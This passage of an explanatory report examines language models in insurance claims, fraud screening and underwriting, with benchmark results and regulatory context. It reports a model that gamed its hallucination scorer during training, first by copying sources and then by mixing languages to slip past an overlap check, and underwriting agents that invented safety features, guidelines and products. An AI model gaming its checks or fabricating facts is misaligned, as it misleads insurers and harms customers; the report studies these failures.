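| None: same repair in different words | 19 | "Replace tire" for a longer description of the same job |
| Part too broad or too narrow | 16 | Sunroof assembly instead of roof track and shade assembly |
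| Missing repair | 17 | Engine, but not the heater hose assembly |
| Right part, wrong action | 6 | Replace the timing cover instead of resealing it |
| Wrong part | 23 | Oil cooler instead of oil filter adapter |

All of these proposals would look normal to an adjuster who had not read the technician's notes. The total of 81 is also suspiciously low. It is 5.4% of the 1,500 answers, whereas people had judged 18.5% of their 200 to be wrong. The paper does not explain the gap. My best guess is that the automated scoring was too lenient. If so, an insurer that relied on one model to grade another would miss most of the errors.

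The fine-tuned model also beat five commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. I would not read much into this comparison, because the models were scored on how similar their output was to the recorded text, which favours a model trained on the technicians' phrasing.

### A hallucination rate of 0.6%

Developers can also train a model to keep closer to its sources, as the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group did with its insurance model INS-S1. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 0.6% for INS-S1, compared with 2.8% for the Qwen model it was built from. The rate comes from HHEM, a test by the company Vectara in which a scoring model judges whether a source document fully supports a summary.

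Zhu and colleagues also used HHEM scores as a reward during training, so they optimised the model for the same scorer that later graded it. At first the model learned to copy the source word for word, which made its output faithful but not very useful. When they penalised copying, it began to mix Chinese and English, which got around the check for overlapping text. They then also penalised mixed languages and repetitive patterns. The final model may well be more faithful than the original, but the 0.6% figure probably makes it look more faithful than it is.

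HHEM is a general test of summaries, and its material doesn't resemble a claim file with faint scans, conflicting witnesses and two versions of a policy. A summary of the kitchen claim that left out the endorsement would also get full marks, as long as everything in it was true. The researchers' own benchmark, INSEva, is about insurance, but its 39,166 items come from sources such as examinations and regulations. The smaller version of INS-S1 scored at most 77.5% on its claims reasoning questions.

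The most realistic figure comes from a blind comparison on real customer queries. After further training for the business, the larger version gave factual answers 92.47% of the time, compared with 89.58% for a Qwen model with the same training. Answering customers is a different job from reading claim files, but an insurer choosing a model should still give the 92% much more weight than the 0.6%.

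### Retrieval and citations

Retrieval reduces fabrication because having the right passage in the input makes the model much more likely to produce the right words. Training can strengthen this effect. Zhu and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model to select relevant passages, refuse when the evidence was missing and answer insurance questions from retrieved text. Its factuality score rose from 74.80 to 88.42 out of 100. The increase measures how much training improved the model's use of retrieved passages, not how much retrieval itself helps.

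Part of the remaining error comes from the search, as with the missing endorsement. Giving the model the whole file would avoid that problem, but Zhu and colleagues say the loss of information in the middle of very long inputs still needs work. Even when the model has the right evidence, patterns from its training can outweigh it. The general models in the warranty study had the text about the sidewall and still proposed a patch. The damage reports that Hogale and colleagues tested had the same weakness, even with marked photographs.

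Citations make errors easier to find. Lieberthal and colleagues required a source and a rationale for every extracted value, and a label showing whether the model had quoted or derived it. A program can check a quotation by searching the document for its words. In the kitchen claim, it would find no "three weeks" in the plumber's report and could block the letter.

A derived value is harder to check. If the model cites "corrosion on the joint" as evidence that a leak lasted 21 days, the search will find those words, but only someone who knows about pipes can tell that they don't establish the duration. Lieberthal and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot fully prevent extractions that are coherent but wrong. Checking the quoted exclusion has a similar limit, because the search can confirm that the words are in the policy but not whether another page cancels them.

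## Flagging suspected fraud

An insurer's fraud screen typically checks a claim when the customer reports the loss and again as evidence arrives. If the screen uses output from the tools described so far, a dent or leak duration fabricated by those tools can become a reason to doubt the customer.

### Inside the screen

Rules are the oldest part of fraud scoring. An insurer might add points to a claim's score if the policy began less than 30 days before the loss, or if nobody called the police after a theft. An adjuster can check the fact that triggered each rule.

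An anomaly score measures how unusual a claim is. For a single quantity x, the simplest version is

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average for similar claims and σ is the standard deviation. If bumper repairs average $900 with a standard deviation of $250, a bill of $1,650 has a score of 3. That may point to an inflated bill, or the car may have expensive paint. Real systems combine many such quantities, often with a predictive model trained on claims that investigators labelled fraudulent.

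Link analysis identifies people, phone numbers, addresses and garages that recur across claims. A ring that stages accidents shows up as a dense cluster, but so do the honest customers of a popular garage. The network grows when insurers share data. According to Insurer Brain's *AI in insurance* (2026), Australia's insurance trade body is working with two technology companies, EXL and Shift Technology, to build a national platform for sharing fraud patterns. Shift, which supplies fraud detection to AXA and others, has analysed more than 2.6 billion policies and claims.

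Image forensics involves checking photographs for signs of editing and for previous use. *An Anti-fraud System for Car Insurance Claim Based on Visual Evidence* (Li, Shen and Dong, 2018) describes an early system that located the damage in a photograph and computed features of it, to catch people claiming twice for the same dent. The US data company Verisk compares photographs across insurers. According to FF News, it found 1,967 duplicates in a sample of 768,000 claim images, or about one in 390. Its shared database now holds more than 600 million images, according to Verisk's *The democratization of fraud*. A duplicate can be innocent, for example if both drivers send their insurers the same picture of one accident.

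Language models can compare the first phone call, the claim form, the police report and the damage report, list any discrepancies, and write the referral note for the special investigation unit (SIU), the insurer's in-house fraud team. Older methods return a score, a match or a broken rule, whereas a language model writes a note that can include events that never happened.

### How many flags are right

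Fraud is rare enough that even a good screen mostly flags honest people. For illustration, if 2% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, a screen that catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the other claims would flag 1,600 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| **Total** | **6,500** | **93,500** | **100,000** |

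The share of flags that are right is 1,600 / 6,500, or about 25%. In general, if p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, s the share of fraud that the screen catches and f the share of honest claims it flags,

share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Catching all the fraud would raise the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent to only 29%. Wrongly flagging 1% of honest claims instead of 5% would raise it to 62%. Reducing false alarms helps more because there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one.

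A 25% chance of fraud is about twelve times the average, which easily justifies a closer look but not a denial. An investigator who sees only a score has some reason to keep that distinction in mind.

### What a written rationale adds

The driver of the silver car reported only a scraped rear bumper, but the damage report also listed a door dent that does not exist. A model might compare the two accounts correctly and still raise a false suspicion, writing: "Claimant reports contact with the rear bumper only. Photographs show a separate dent to the left rear door, suggesting earlier damage."

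If a model gave inconsistent answers about a single photograph, like those Hogale and colleagues saw, a later step could mistake them for a conflict in the claimant's evidence. The model could also create a false contradiction by inventing a remark from the phone call.

Suppose a careful reader would find a real discrepancy in half of the 1,600 fraudulent claims and in 5% of the 4,900 honest ones. That gives 800 fraudulent and 245 honest claims, so about 77% of the flagged claims with a real discrepancy are fraudulent. If the model also invents a discrepancy in one in five of the files that have none, it adds 160 fraudulent and 931 honest claims. Only 45% of the notes that report a discrepancy then concern fraud, but an investigator who trusts them will still treat each claim as 77% likely to be fraudulent.

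Written explanations of why a picture looks fake have the same problem. *VERITAS* (2025), which presents a system for generating such explanations, includes a sample that cites "misaligned fur direction" on a vehicle. An adjuster would dismiss that. Another sample lists a front bumper that appears disconnected from the car body as a sign of a synthetic image. That would look reasonable in a claim file, but collisions also detach bumpers.

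### After the flag

An adjuster may first ask for original photographs, receipts or phone records. If doubts remain, the special investigation unit (SIU) can inspect the property, interview witnesses or question the claimant under oath. The insurer may then pay, reduce or deny the claim, cancel the policy, or report the claimant to a fraud bureau. For most honest claimants the main harm is probably delay, which can be serious for someone without a car or a working kitchen. Some groups may also face more delay than others, as the plaintiffs in *Huskey v. State Farm* allege about Black homeowners.

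A claimant flagged for suspected fraud often hears only that the insurer needs more information. California's claims regulations normally give an insurer 40 days after receiving proof of the claim to accept or deny it, or 80 days if it has a reasonable basis, supported by "specific information", for suspecting fraud. The regulations do not require the insurer to disclose anything that would alert the claimant to a fraud investigation.

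The secrecy is meant to deny fraudsters time to prepare. But the driver of the silver car can't explain that her door is undamaged if nobody mentions the door. An invented discrepancy is also very specific, so it could appear to justify the longer deadline.

### Claim evidence made with AI

Insurers have good reason to examine photographs more closely. Aviva (2026), a large UK insurer, reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but does not say how many. In total, it identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million across its brands in 2025, some of which may be honest.

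Another UK insurer, Admiral, saw fraud rise by 71% in 2025 and attributed this partly to generative AI, according to *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud*, a guide from the vendor DriveX that cites BBC Wales. Better detection could account for part of the rise.

Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) surveyed 1,000 US consumers and 300 claims professionals in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the consumers, 36% said they were at least somewhat likely to make a small edit to strengthen a claim, even against the insurer's rules, and 13% thought it acceptable to create a photograph of damage that never occurred. Of the professionals, 99% had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents, and 66% believed that such fraud often or very often goes undetected. Verisk sells detection software. The survey collected opinions and recollections, so it does not show how many claims contain altered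 evidence.

Signs of editing in a photograph are weak evidence of fraud. In the same survey, about 41% of consumers considered it acceptable to repair a blurry or damaged photograph so that the claimed damage is visible. An AI sharpening tool may add detail that the camera never recorded, even when the damage is real.

People can also use altered images when buying insurance. In the Dutch Association of Insurers' *AI: a curse or a blessing*, Niels van der Laan of the consultancy Milliman described how an owner could make a badly damaged car look new in a photograph, buy comprehensive cover and claim for the damage later. He thought this might be an even greater risk than fake claims in the Dutch market.

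### Telling real damage from generated damage

*Accidents that never happened*, Milliman's study of motor fraud (Gaweda, van Es et al., 2025), found that even experienced professionals did no better than chance at spotting AI-manipulated damage. Van der Laan reported an average score of 46% on twenty images, with no significant difference between people with and without fraud detection experience.

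In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) compared people with software. They collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in disputes, including car damage and receipts, and had each of six image generators imitate every photograph.

| Judge | Real images called synthetic | Generated images caught |
|---|---|---|
| 136 people without forensic training | 35.8% | 65.4% |
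| Four vision-language models, average | 0% | 44.1% |
| Three specialist detectors | 2.5% or less | 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% |

People rejected 38% of the real car damage photographs and 51% of the real receipts as fake, often because the receipts were creased or warped. The four vision-language models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, instead tended to accept fakes, and caught only 5.9% of the images from the hardest generator, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. Newer models have since replaced all four.

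The four models' confidence ratings were misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% when it rated it 7. When it called an image real, 96% of its explanations relied on stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of AI artefacts. Consulting another model would not have helped much either, since 39% of the generated images fooled all four.

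The models flagged none of the 200 real photographs as fake, but a sample that small cannot rule out a false alarm rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, 98,000 honest claims with one photograph each would produce 1,470 false flags. The result may also depend on picture quality. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random generated image as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. On difficult images, the median vision-language model scored 0.625, which fell to 0.538 after compression, blurring and similar processing. In the paper's error analysis, processing made a vision-language model call more real images fake. Claim photographs often go through an app or messaging service that compresses them.

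The results of specialist detectors depend heavily on the threshold at which they raise an alarm. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve of them on real smartphone photographs. One was UnivFD, which caught none of the generated images in Tan and colleagues' test. It flagged 0.2% of the real photographs when its threshold was set on older fakes, and 39.1% when the threshold was set on modern AI images. At the higher rate, 98,000 honest claims would produce about 38,000 false flags. An insurer that knows only a vendor's headline accuracy cannot tell how many honest claims the detector will flag.

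Newer phones may make this harder. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) explains that some phone cameras now use generative AI for digital zoom and night photography, and that this can add content that was not in the scene. A driver who photographs a crash at night may therefore submit a genuine picture with some generated detail. Almost none of von Stryk and Keuper's photographs came from phones released since 2021, so their results provide little evidence about this effect. O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* that some investigators already worry about false alarms.

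Training on suitable examples helps. The best detector that Gushchin and colleagues trained on their own data reached 0.752 on the hardest processed images, compared with 0.550 for the best conventional detector without that training. In *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to find and locate AI edits about as well as leading forgery detectors. This result is more relevant to a photo edited to exaggerate a dent than tests on wholly generated images are. But many insurers use less specialised tools. In Verisk's survey, 58% used general consumer tools to detect AI images, and 35% of insurers named too many false positives as a top challenge. Gaweda and colleagues note that many online detectors also require the insurer to upload sensitive customer data.

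Better evidence would reduce the need to judge a claim by the pixels in a photograph. Van der Laan suggests asking for a video, using an app that takes photographs live, or reading data from the car. A short video of the silver car would settle the matter.

### Legal protection for fraud reports

US law encourages insurers to report suspected fraud. New York, for example, requires insurers to report a transaction to the state within 30 days of determining that it appears fraudulent. States also protect those who report. The NAIC's Insurance Fraud Prevention Model Act, which states can adopt, shields people from civil liability for giving the authorities information about suspected fraud, unless they acted with actual malice. New York's own immunity does not cover people who report fraudulently or in bad faith.

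This would make it hard for the driver of the silver car to sue over a false report, because the adjuster who forwarded the note believed it. Where courts define actual malice as knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true, failing to investigate is generally not enough by itself to prove malice. An adjuster who never opened the photograph could therefore be better protected than one who opened it, had serious doubts and sent the report anyway.

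California's law on workers' compensation fraud has a more useful condition. It protects an insurer only if the insurer acts in good faith and without malice, and reasonably believes that the known facts, "obtained by reasonable efforts", justify its action. Under that wording, an insurer would find it harder to defend forwarding a machine-written note without looking at the evidence.

Even if an insurer is immune from liability for reporting suspected fraud, it can still violate claims-practices law by denying the claim without a reasonable investigation, and in many states the customer can sue for bad faith. Insurers also have a financial reason to clear false flags early, because investigators are expensive. The incentive to check flags is probably weakest when a claimant gives up after repeated requests for documents. The insurer then saves the payment, has no denial to defend and may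 count the claim as fraud prevented. If that label enters the training data, the next fraud model will learn from it.

### Fraud detection under the EU AI Act

Under the text of the EU AI Act, detecting fraud in insurance claims is fairly clearly not a high-risk use, the category that carries the Act's heaviest duties. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not claims handling or the detection of insurance fraud. Accounts of the Act still disagree on whether fraud detection is high-risk.

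The confusion may come from a neighbouring entry on creditworthiness, which exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. That exemption applies only to the credit entry. An insurer's claims-screening system does not need it, because generally no high-risk entry covers such a system. Fraud-detection systems are also not high-risk under Recital 58, but only if EU law provides for them to detect fraud in the offering of financial services.

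A tool that checks life or health insurance applications for false answers is harder to classify. If its score affects whether the insurer accepts an applicant or how much it charges, the tool is arguably part of risk assessment, and the entry for life and health insurance contains no exemption for fraud detection.

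## Assessing applicants with language-model agents

Insurers can usually check a claim against photographs, bills or witnesses, but an application consists mostly of the applicant's own account of a business or home that the insurer may never visit. A false statement in an application can stay on file for years, because the insurer has little reason to check it until the customer files a claim.

AI is already common in underwriting. Verisk's *Carriers Adapt Strategically as AI Transforms Insurance Underwriting* reports that 70% of the insurance professionals in a survey with Reuters Insights had moved it into full production. That figure is for AI in general, and language-model agents are newer. Most of the public evidence on these agents comes from tests with fictional applicants.

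### From submission to recommendation

Suppose a workshop with nine employees applies for property insurance. The broker's email gives the workshop's address, revenue and payroll, and one line about its work: "We restore and resell antique furniture." The underwriter passes the email to an agent, a language model that can use tools. At each turn, the model writes either a message to the underwriter or a tool request, such as a database query. Software carries out each request and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

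The agent first extracts the facts from the email. It then picks a six-digit code for the business from the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS). This choice matters a lot because a workshop that sprays lacquer is much more likely to catch fire than a furniture shop, which is a fairly ordinary risk.

The agent then uses the code to check the insurer's guidelines and see whether the workshop is within the insurer's "appetite", meaning the kinds of business it wants to insure. A single question can take several queries. In one test, an agent had to find out whether an applicant counted as a small business. The official definition used NAICS codes from 2012, but the agent could look up only 2022 codes. It had to convert the 2022 code to a 2017 code and then to a 2012 code, and then check another table to see whether the threshold for that industry was in employees or revenue.

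The email doesn't mention sprinklers, so the agent should ask about them. If it writes "fully sprinklered", it has put an invented safety feature in the file. Finally, the agent recommends accepting the application, declining it or referring it to a senior underwriter. It also suggests a deductible and a limit, which is the most the policy will pay, and may propose other products.

The invented sprinklers make the workshop look safer, so its owner probably gets a better price and has no reason to complain. After a fire, an investigator will find no sprinklers, and the insurer may accuse the owner of misdescribing the building. The original email would clear the owner, if the insurer kept it.

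### A fictional insurer with its own rules

Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, tested 13 models on underwriting tasks. The researchers work for Snorkel AI, which sells expert-made data for training and testing AI. Their benchmark, UNDERWRITE, simulates a company, All National Insurance, with written guidelines, a database of nine tables and several overlapping tools. Some of the rules exist only at this company, so a model can't have learned them in training.

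GPT-4.1 generated profiles of 3,000 fictional businesses and also played the human underwriter in each conversation. It gave at most two facts per reply, so the agents had to ask for what they needed, and it answered "I do not know" when it lacked the information. The 300 tasks were of six types: checking appetite, checking small-business status, classifying the business, setting limits, setting deductibles and suggesting other products.

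Chartered underwriters reviewed the tasks for realism. They accepted 55% in the first round and 88% after revisions, and only accepted tasks went into the benchmark. They also reviewed the system as a whole in two sessions totaling 45 minutes, which seems short for what Dsouza and colleagues describe as an "expert-first" benchmark. A language model compared the agents' final answers with reference answers based on the company's rules. It agreed with a human annotator on more than 95% of 100 sampled conversations.

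Eight of the 13 models show the range of results:

| Model | Correct | Conversation not completed | "I do not know" replies per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.3% | 0.3% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Grok 4 | 83.3% | 9.3% | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.3% | 0.3% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 0.3% | 1.61 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 71.7% | 0% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 47.0% | 1.0% | 1.53 |
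| GPT OSS 120B | 30.0% | 24.3% | 0.29 |

The paper's text gives the top score as 88.3% instead of 90.3%. The margin of error with 300 tasks is more than three points, so this two-point discrepancy matters little.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 have the same score, but they failed in different ways. A wrong answer is harder for an underwriter to notice than an agent stopping without an answer, because it looks much like a right one. If the scoring counted every incomplete conversation as wrong, Grok 4 gave a wrong final answer in about 7% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 9%, and GPT-5 in about 17%.

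Failed tool calls were a poor indicator of accuracy. At least one call failed in 32% of conversations, but the better models usually read the error message and tried again. A database returns an error when a query names a column that doesn't exist, but not when a model invents a fact about a building.

Wrong answers also tended to be longer than right ones and to involve fewer steps. On one task, GPT-5 Nano produced more than 7,000 tokens without looking anything up and got the answer wrong, while Claude Haiku 4.5 got it right with fewer than 400 tokens and one successful tool call. An underwriter who trusted the more thorough-looking rationale would have chosen the wrong answer.

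### The same application four times

Dsouza and colleagues also ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to four times on each task, and counted a task as solved only if every run was correct. If p is the chance that a model gets a particular task right in one run, then

score for k runs = average of pᵏ over all tasks.

If a model always fails the same tasks and passes the rest, requiring it to succeed in every run doesn't lower its score. A model with a 90% chance of success on each task would fall to 0.9⁴, or about 66%, over four runs. The measured drop was roughly 20%, so many of the errors were on applications that the model handled correctly in other runs.

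An insurer that tests each case once can easily miss errors that appear only in some runs. Two identical workshops could get different deductibles on the same day, even without an update to the model, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that insurers must treat like risks alike. Running each application several times and comparing the answers would reveal this inconsistency cheaply, but it would not expose a false statement that recurs in every run.

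### Products the insurer did not sell

All National sells six kinds of cover: property, general liability, auto, workers' compensation, cyber, and a package called a business owners policy. On the product recommendation tasks, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano named products outside this list 58–66% of the time. These included equipment breakdown cover and errors and omissions cover, which pays for professional mistakes.

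All the invented products are common elsewhere in the industry. The models had access to the company's guidelines but answered from general knowledge of insurance, much as the general models in the warranty study proposed patching tyres that needed replacing. The invented products also led agents to ask the underwriter for details that mattered only for cover the company didn't offer.

Larger models had made the same mistake in an earlier round of tests. Snorkel AI's *Building the benchmark* (2025) reports that OpenAI's top models invented products 15–45% of the time on these tasks. Product recommendations were the hardest task in that round, with average accuracy of 38%, compared with 78% for deductibles. The guidelines listed default deductibles that applied to many businesses, so an agent that read them had a good chance of being right. In the later test, the three most accurate models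 rarely invented products.

Dsouza and colleagues looked for further evidence that general knowledge was displacing the company's rules. They showed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each task and its correct answer, without the company's resources, and asked how surprising the answer was. Claude Haiku 4.5 had solved nearly all of the least surprising tasks but only 66% of the most surprising ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell much less, from 92% to 88%. This pattern fits the explanation that general knowledge was displacing the rules, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed only modestly in their ratings, and surprising tasks may be harder for other reasons.

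The 58–66% figure covers only invented products. The researchers first tried to detect fabrications of every kind with a language model, but it raised too many false alarms and often flagged ordinary reasoning mistakes. They settled for a detector that compares product names with the company's list. An invented sprinkler system, revenue threshold or guideline clause would not have counted. The low rates for the best models therefore show only that they seldom invented products.

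A product name is also one of the easier fabrications for a person to catch, since anyone who works at All National knows what the company sells. An underwriter is much less likely to remember whether the guidelines require a $5,000 deductible for workshops that use lacquer.

Tests in Chinese gave broadly similar results. In *INSEva*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 38,704 insurance examples. For customer-service dialogues, they split each answer into statements and measured the share that the supplied documents supported. This was 82% for GPT-4o and 75% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 covered 88% of the required content, compared with 81% for GPT-4o, but it also added more that the documents didn't contain.

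Some of those additions may have been true, and a language model did the scoring. The dialogues also differ from underwriting, and both models are now old. A second Chinese benchmark covers underwriting more directly. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning about underwriting and claims was a common weakness among the 11 models tested.

### Results for later models

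*SnorkelUnderwrite*, from Snorkel AI, lists later runs of the original benchmark, in which GPT-5.4 ranks first at 91%. The company has since archived the test. The test's automatic judge matched human reviewers on 94.5% of a sample, so some of the remaining errors may be scoring mistakes, and the test can no longer separate good models from slightly better ones. The list shows only overall correctness, not whether GPT-5.4 still invents products.

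The successor, SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0, is much harder and requires auditable decisions from incomplete evidence spread over several places. According to Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, Grok 4.7 leads with 30.5%, followed by GLM 5.3 with 30.4% and Nemotron 3 Ultra with 30.0%. Nemotron's third place is odd, because it comes last of 14 models on Snorkel's overall index. The benchmark is proprietary, so outsiders can't check whether the low scores reflect bad underwriting or strict scoring rules.

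Training on similar tasks seems to help a lot. Snorkel AI's *Enterprise environments* advertises that a model trained in its simulated companies improved from 10.9% to 42.0% on insurance underwriting. An insurer's real rules may differ from the simulated ones, so the gain might not fully carry over.

Newer models do very well on simpler work. *How well does AI handle insurance tasks?*, a November 2026 test by the insurance company Coverage Cat, covered applications from the customer's side. Agents had to find missing facts, choose an offer for which the customer qualified, and submit it only with the customer's consent. Five of the 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, passed all 48 of these tasks.

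Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the correct values in all 48 tasks but passed only 33, because its answers to the other 15 broke the required format. With a more specific template, it passed 95 of 96 attempts. An insurer that looked only at the first score would have rejected the model for its formatting.

Coverage Cat required exact quotations from the policy documents, which is a good check for invented citations, but it did not check every sentence. Even a perfect score on 48 independent tasks would be compatible with a failure rate of about 6%, and these tasks are not fully independent because they share eight rule templates. AI wrote the tasks and answer keys, and no independent insurance expert has reviewed them.

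### A second agent as critic

A second agent can look for an agent's mistakes before a person sees the result. Roy and Singh (2026) built such a system in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*. The first agent reads the submission, retrieves passages from the underwriting manual and drafts a recommendation with sources. A critic then receives the draft and the reasoning behind it, with instructions to act as a skeptical reviewer, check every stated fact against the submission and test the decision against at least one hypothetical scenario. The first agent revises the draft once, and a human underwriter decides.

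Roy and Singh tested the system on 500 cases from a Snorkel dataset of underwriting conversations. They classed 100 as simple, 250 as medium and 150 as complex, and used experienced underwriters' decisions as the standard.

| Measure | First agent alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with fabricated content | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Correct decisions | 92% | 96% |
| Correct decisions in complex cases | 85% | 93% |
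| Risky applications wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Cases with a missing risk factor | 35% | 12% |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |

The fabrications included a monitored alarm system that the submission didn't mention and guidelines that didn't exist. With the critic, the reviewers found no fabrications they thought could change a decision. The critic also flagged conflicts between documents. One restaurant stated in its application that it served no alcohol, but its menu listed a full bar with cocktails. The first agent had recommended standard restaurant rates, but after the critic objected, it made acceptance conditional on clarifying this.

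This is a large improvement for about 26 cents more per case. Some of the critic's success makes sense even though both agents are Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the critic's task is much easier. The first agent has to write a whole recommendation, while the critic can check one sentence at a time against the submission, which works well for something like the alarm.

Both agents can still miss the same thing. In one case, neither fully recognised that a daycare centre on the premises triggered a special underwriting rule. The study did not test a critic built on a different model, so we can't tell from its results how many of the remaining errors come from weaknesses the agents share. Roy and Singh suggest that a critic trained on past underwriting reviews might do better.

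Shared errors seem most likely when a false statement sounds normal for the industry. If the first agent offers equipment breakdown cover to an All National customer, a critic with the same general knowledge may miss the error unless it checks the product list. A critic from another developer would probably help, but different models can share weaknesses, as they did with the fake photographs in Tan and colleagues' test.

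The exact percentages deserve some caution because a rate of 11.3% isn't possible with 500 cases (56 would be 11.2% and 57 would be 11.4%). Roy and Singh also describe inspection reports and a menu, but Snorkel's description of its data lists brief company facts such as revenue and payroll, so it is unclear where the reports and menu came from. Roy and Singh treat their results as an upper bound on performance in real use because the cases were tidier than real submissions.

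Even at 3.8%, about one recommendation in 26 would contain a fabrication. The human underwriter in this system spends 5 to 10 minutes on a case that used to take about two hours. That is enough time to check a few cited facts, but probably not to reread a long submission for something both agents missed.

### Roofs seen from the air

Home insurers can assess a property without asking its owner anything. A supplier photographs the area from aircraft, drones or satellites. Software matches each picture to an address, outlines the roof and classifies its material and apparent condition. It may also look for overhanging trees or a swimming pool. The insurer can use the results to set a price, refuse a renewal or require a new roof.

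These systems have usually been specialist image models rather than agents. There is little public data on how often they misjudge a roof. Liu and colleagues found weak results on drone photographs of roads, which gives some reason to doubt fine judgments made from aerial images, although the results may not apply to roofs.

Some errors come from the input data rather than the model. If the owner replaced the roof in May and the picture dates from March, the software may describe the picture correctly and still be wrong about the house. If the address data are slightly off, it may assess the neighbour's roof. The software can also misread the picture, for example by treating a shadow or a patch of moss as damage. A vision-language model could describe that shadow as "missing shingles along the north slope", which an underwriter would find more convincing than a low score.

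The date on the picture would reveal an outdated image, and a map would reveal the wrong building. Identifying the shadow might take a second photograph or an inspection. Unlike the workshop owner whose sprinklers did not exist, an owner whose application is refused has an incentive to point out such mistakes, but can do so only after learning that the refusal was based on a photograph.

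## What regulators require insurers to document and show examiners

State insurance departments oversee companies that make thousands of claims and underwriting decisions. Their staff can review only a sample of the files, so they rely on insurers' documentation of their systems for the rest. US and EU authorities have therefore concentrated on governance, which covers who is accountable for a model, how risky the insurer considers it and how the insurer tests it. An insurer could keep all of these records properly even if its model regularly made up facts about claims, such as how long a pipe had been leaking.

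### The Model Bulletin

The NAIC's Model Bulletin of December 2023 is a template for a letter from a state's insurance department to the companies it licenses, and it takes effect in a state only when the department issues it. By spring 2025, 23 states and the District of Columbia had issued it, and the total may be slightly higher now. California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance.

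The bulletin creates no new offence because it only interprets existing statutes. Insurers may show that they comply with those statutes in ways the bulletin does not describe. To fine an insurer, a department must therefore show that the insurer breached a statute, and a missing AI policy would not be enough by itself.

The central standard predates AI. Under the bulletin, insurers' decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", whatever tools they use. Denying the kitchen claim because of a three-week leak that nobody recorded would clearly be inaccurate. But someone first has to find the sentence about the leak, and regulators rely mostly on the insurer to do that.

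Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme for AI that makes or supports regulated decisions. Senior managers run the programme and answer to the board or one of its committees. It should cover AI systems from design to retirement, including those the insurer bought. It should also provide for telling affected customers that the insurer uses AI.

How strict the controls are depends on the insurer's own assessment of the risk to consumers. The insurer should consider what kind of decision the system informs, how much harm an error could do, how far people take part in the final decision, whether it can explain the outcome to the customer, and how much it relies on outside suppliers. An insurer might reasonably rate a tool that only summarises files as low-risk, because an adjuster makes the decision. The tool would then be under the lightest controls, even though the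 false 2019 back injury came from a tool of this kind.

The bulletin defines generative AI as systems that generate data, text, images, sounds or video similar to existing content but not directly copied from it. The definition does not address whether the content is true, and the bulletin sets no separate expectations for these systems. Some of its most detailed expectations concern "predictive models", which it defines as the mining of historic data to identify patterns and predict outcomes. Insurers should keep an inventory of these models, document how they developed and use each one, and check for problems such as drift, a decline in performance as conditions change. A language model that summarises medical records fits that definition poorly. Careful insurers will still include it in the inventory because the general programme covers it, but others could argue for leaving it out.

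During an investigation or market conduct examination, a department may ask for the written programme, evidence that the company follows it, and records of data, validation and testing. It may also ask about a particular model and its outcomes. This power matters most for detecting fabrication because it lets an examiner check what the software wrote about a customer, as well as the company's internal policies. But an examiner is unlikely to use it on a tool that nobody has flagged.

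### The examination questions

The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement is a set of questions that examiners can ask about all this. Regulators do not have to use it, Iowa insurance commissioner Doug Ommen explained in Hilton's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* notes that it is not a product certification, a rating system or a new law.

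Version 5.0 dates from the end of August 2026. The NAIC planned two rounds of public comment on it and its successor, then a vote on version 7.0 at the autumn meeting. The NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026) agenda lists that meeting for 14–17 November in Dallas. It is unclear whether the regulators adopted version 7.0 there, and its wording may differ from that of the version described here.

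**Exhibit A** measures how much AI an insurer uses. The insurer reports the number of systems in each of 13 areas, from marketing to reinsurance, and how many are recent. It also counts the models that have a direct consumer impact or a material financial impact. For the areas an examiner selects, the insurer may have to list its models with the use, risk level and consumer impact of each.

The direct-impact count depends on the difference between supporting a decision and augmenting or automating it. Four tools show how this works:

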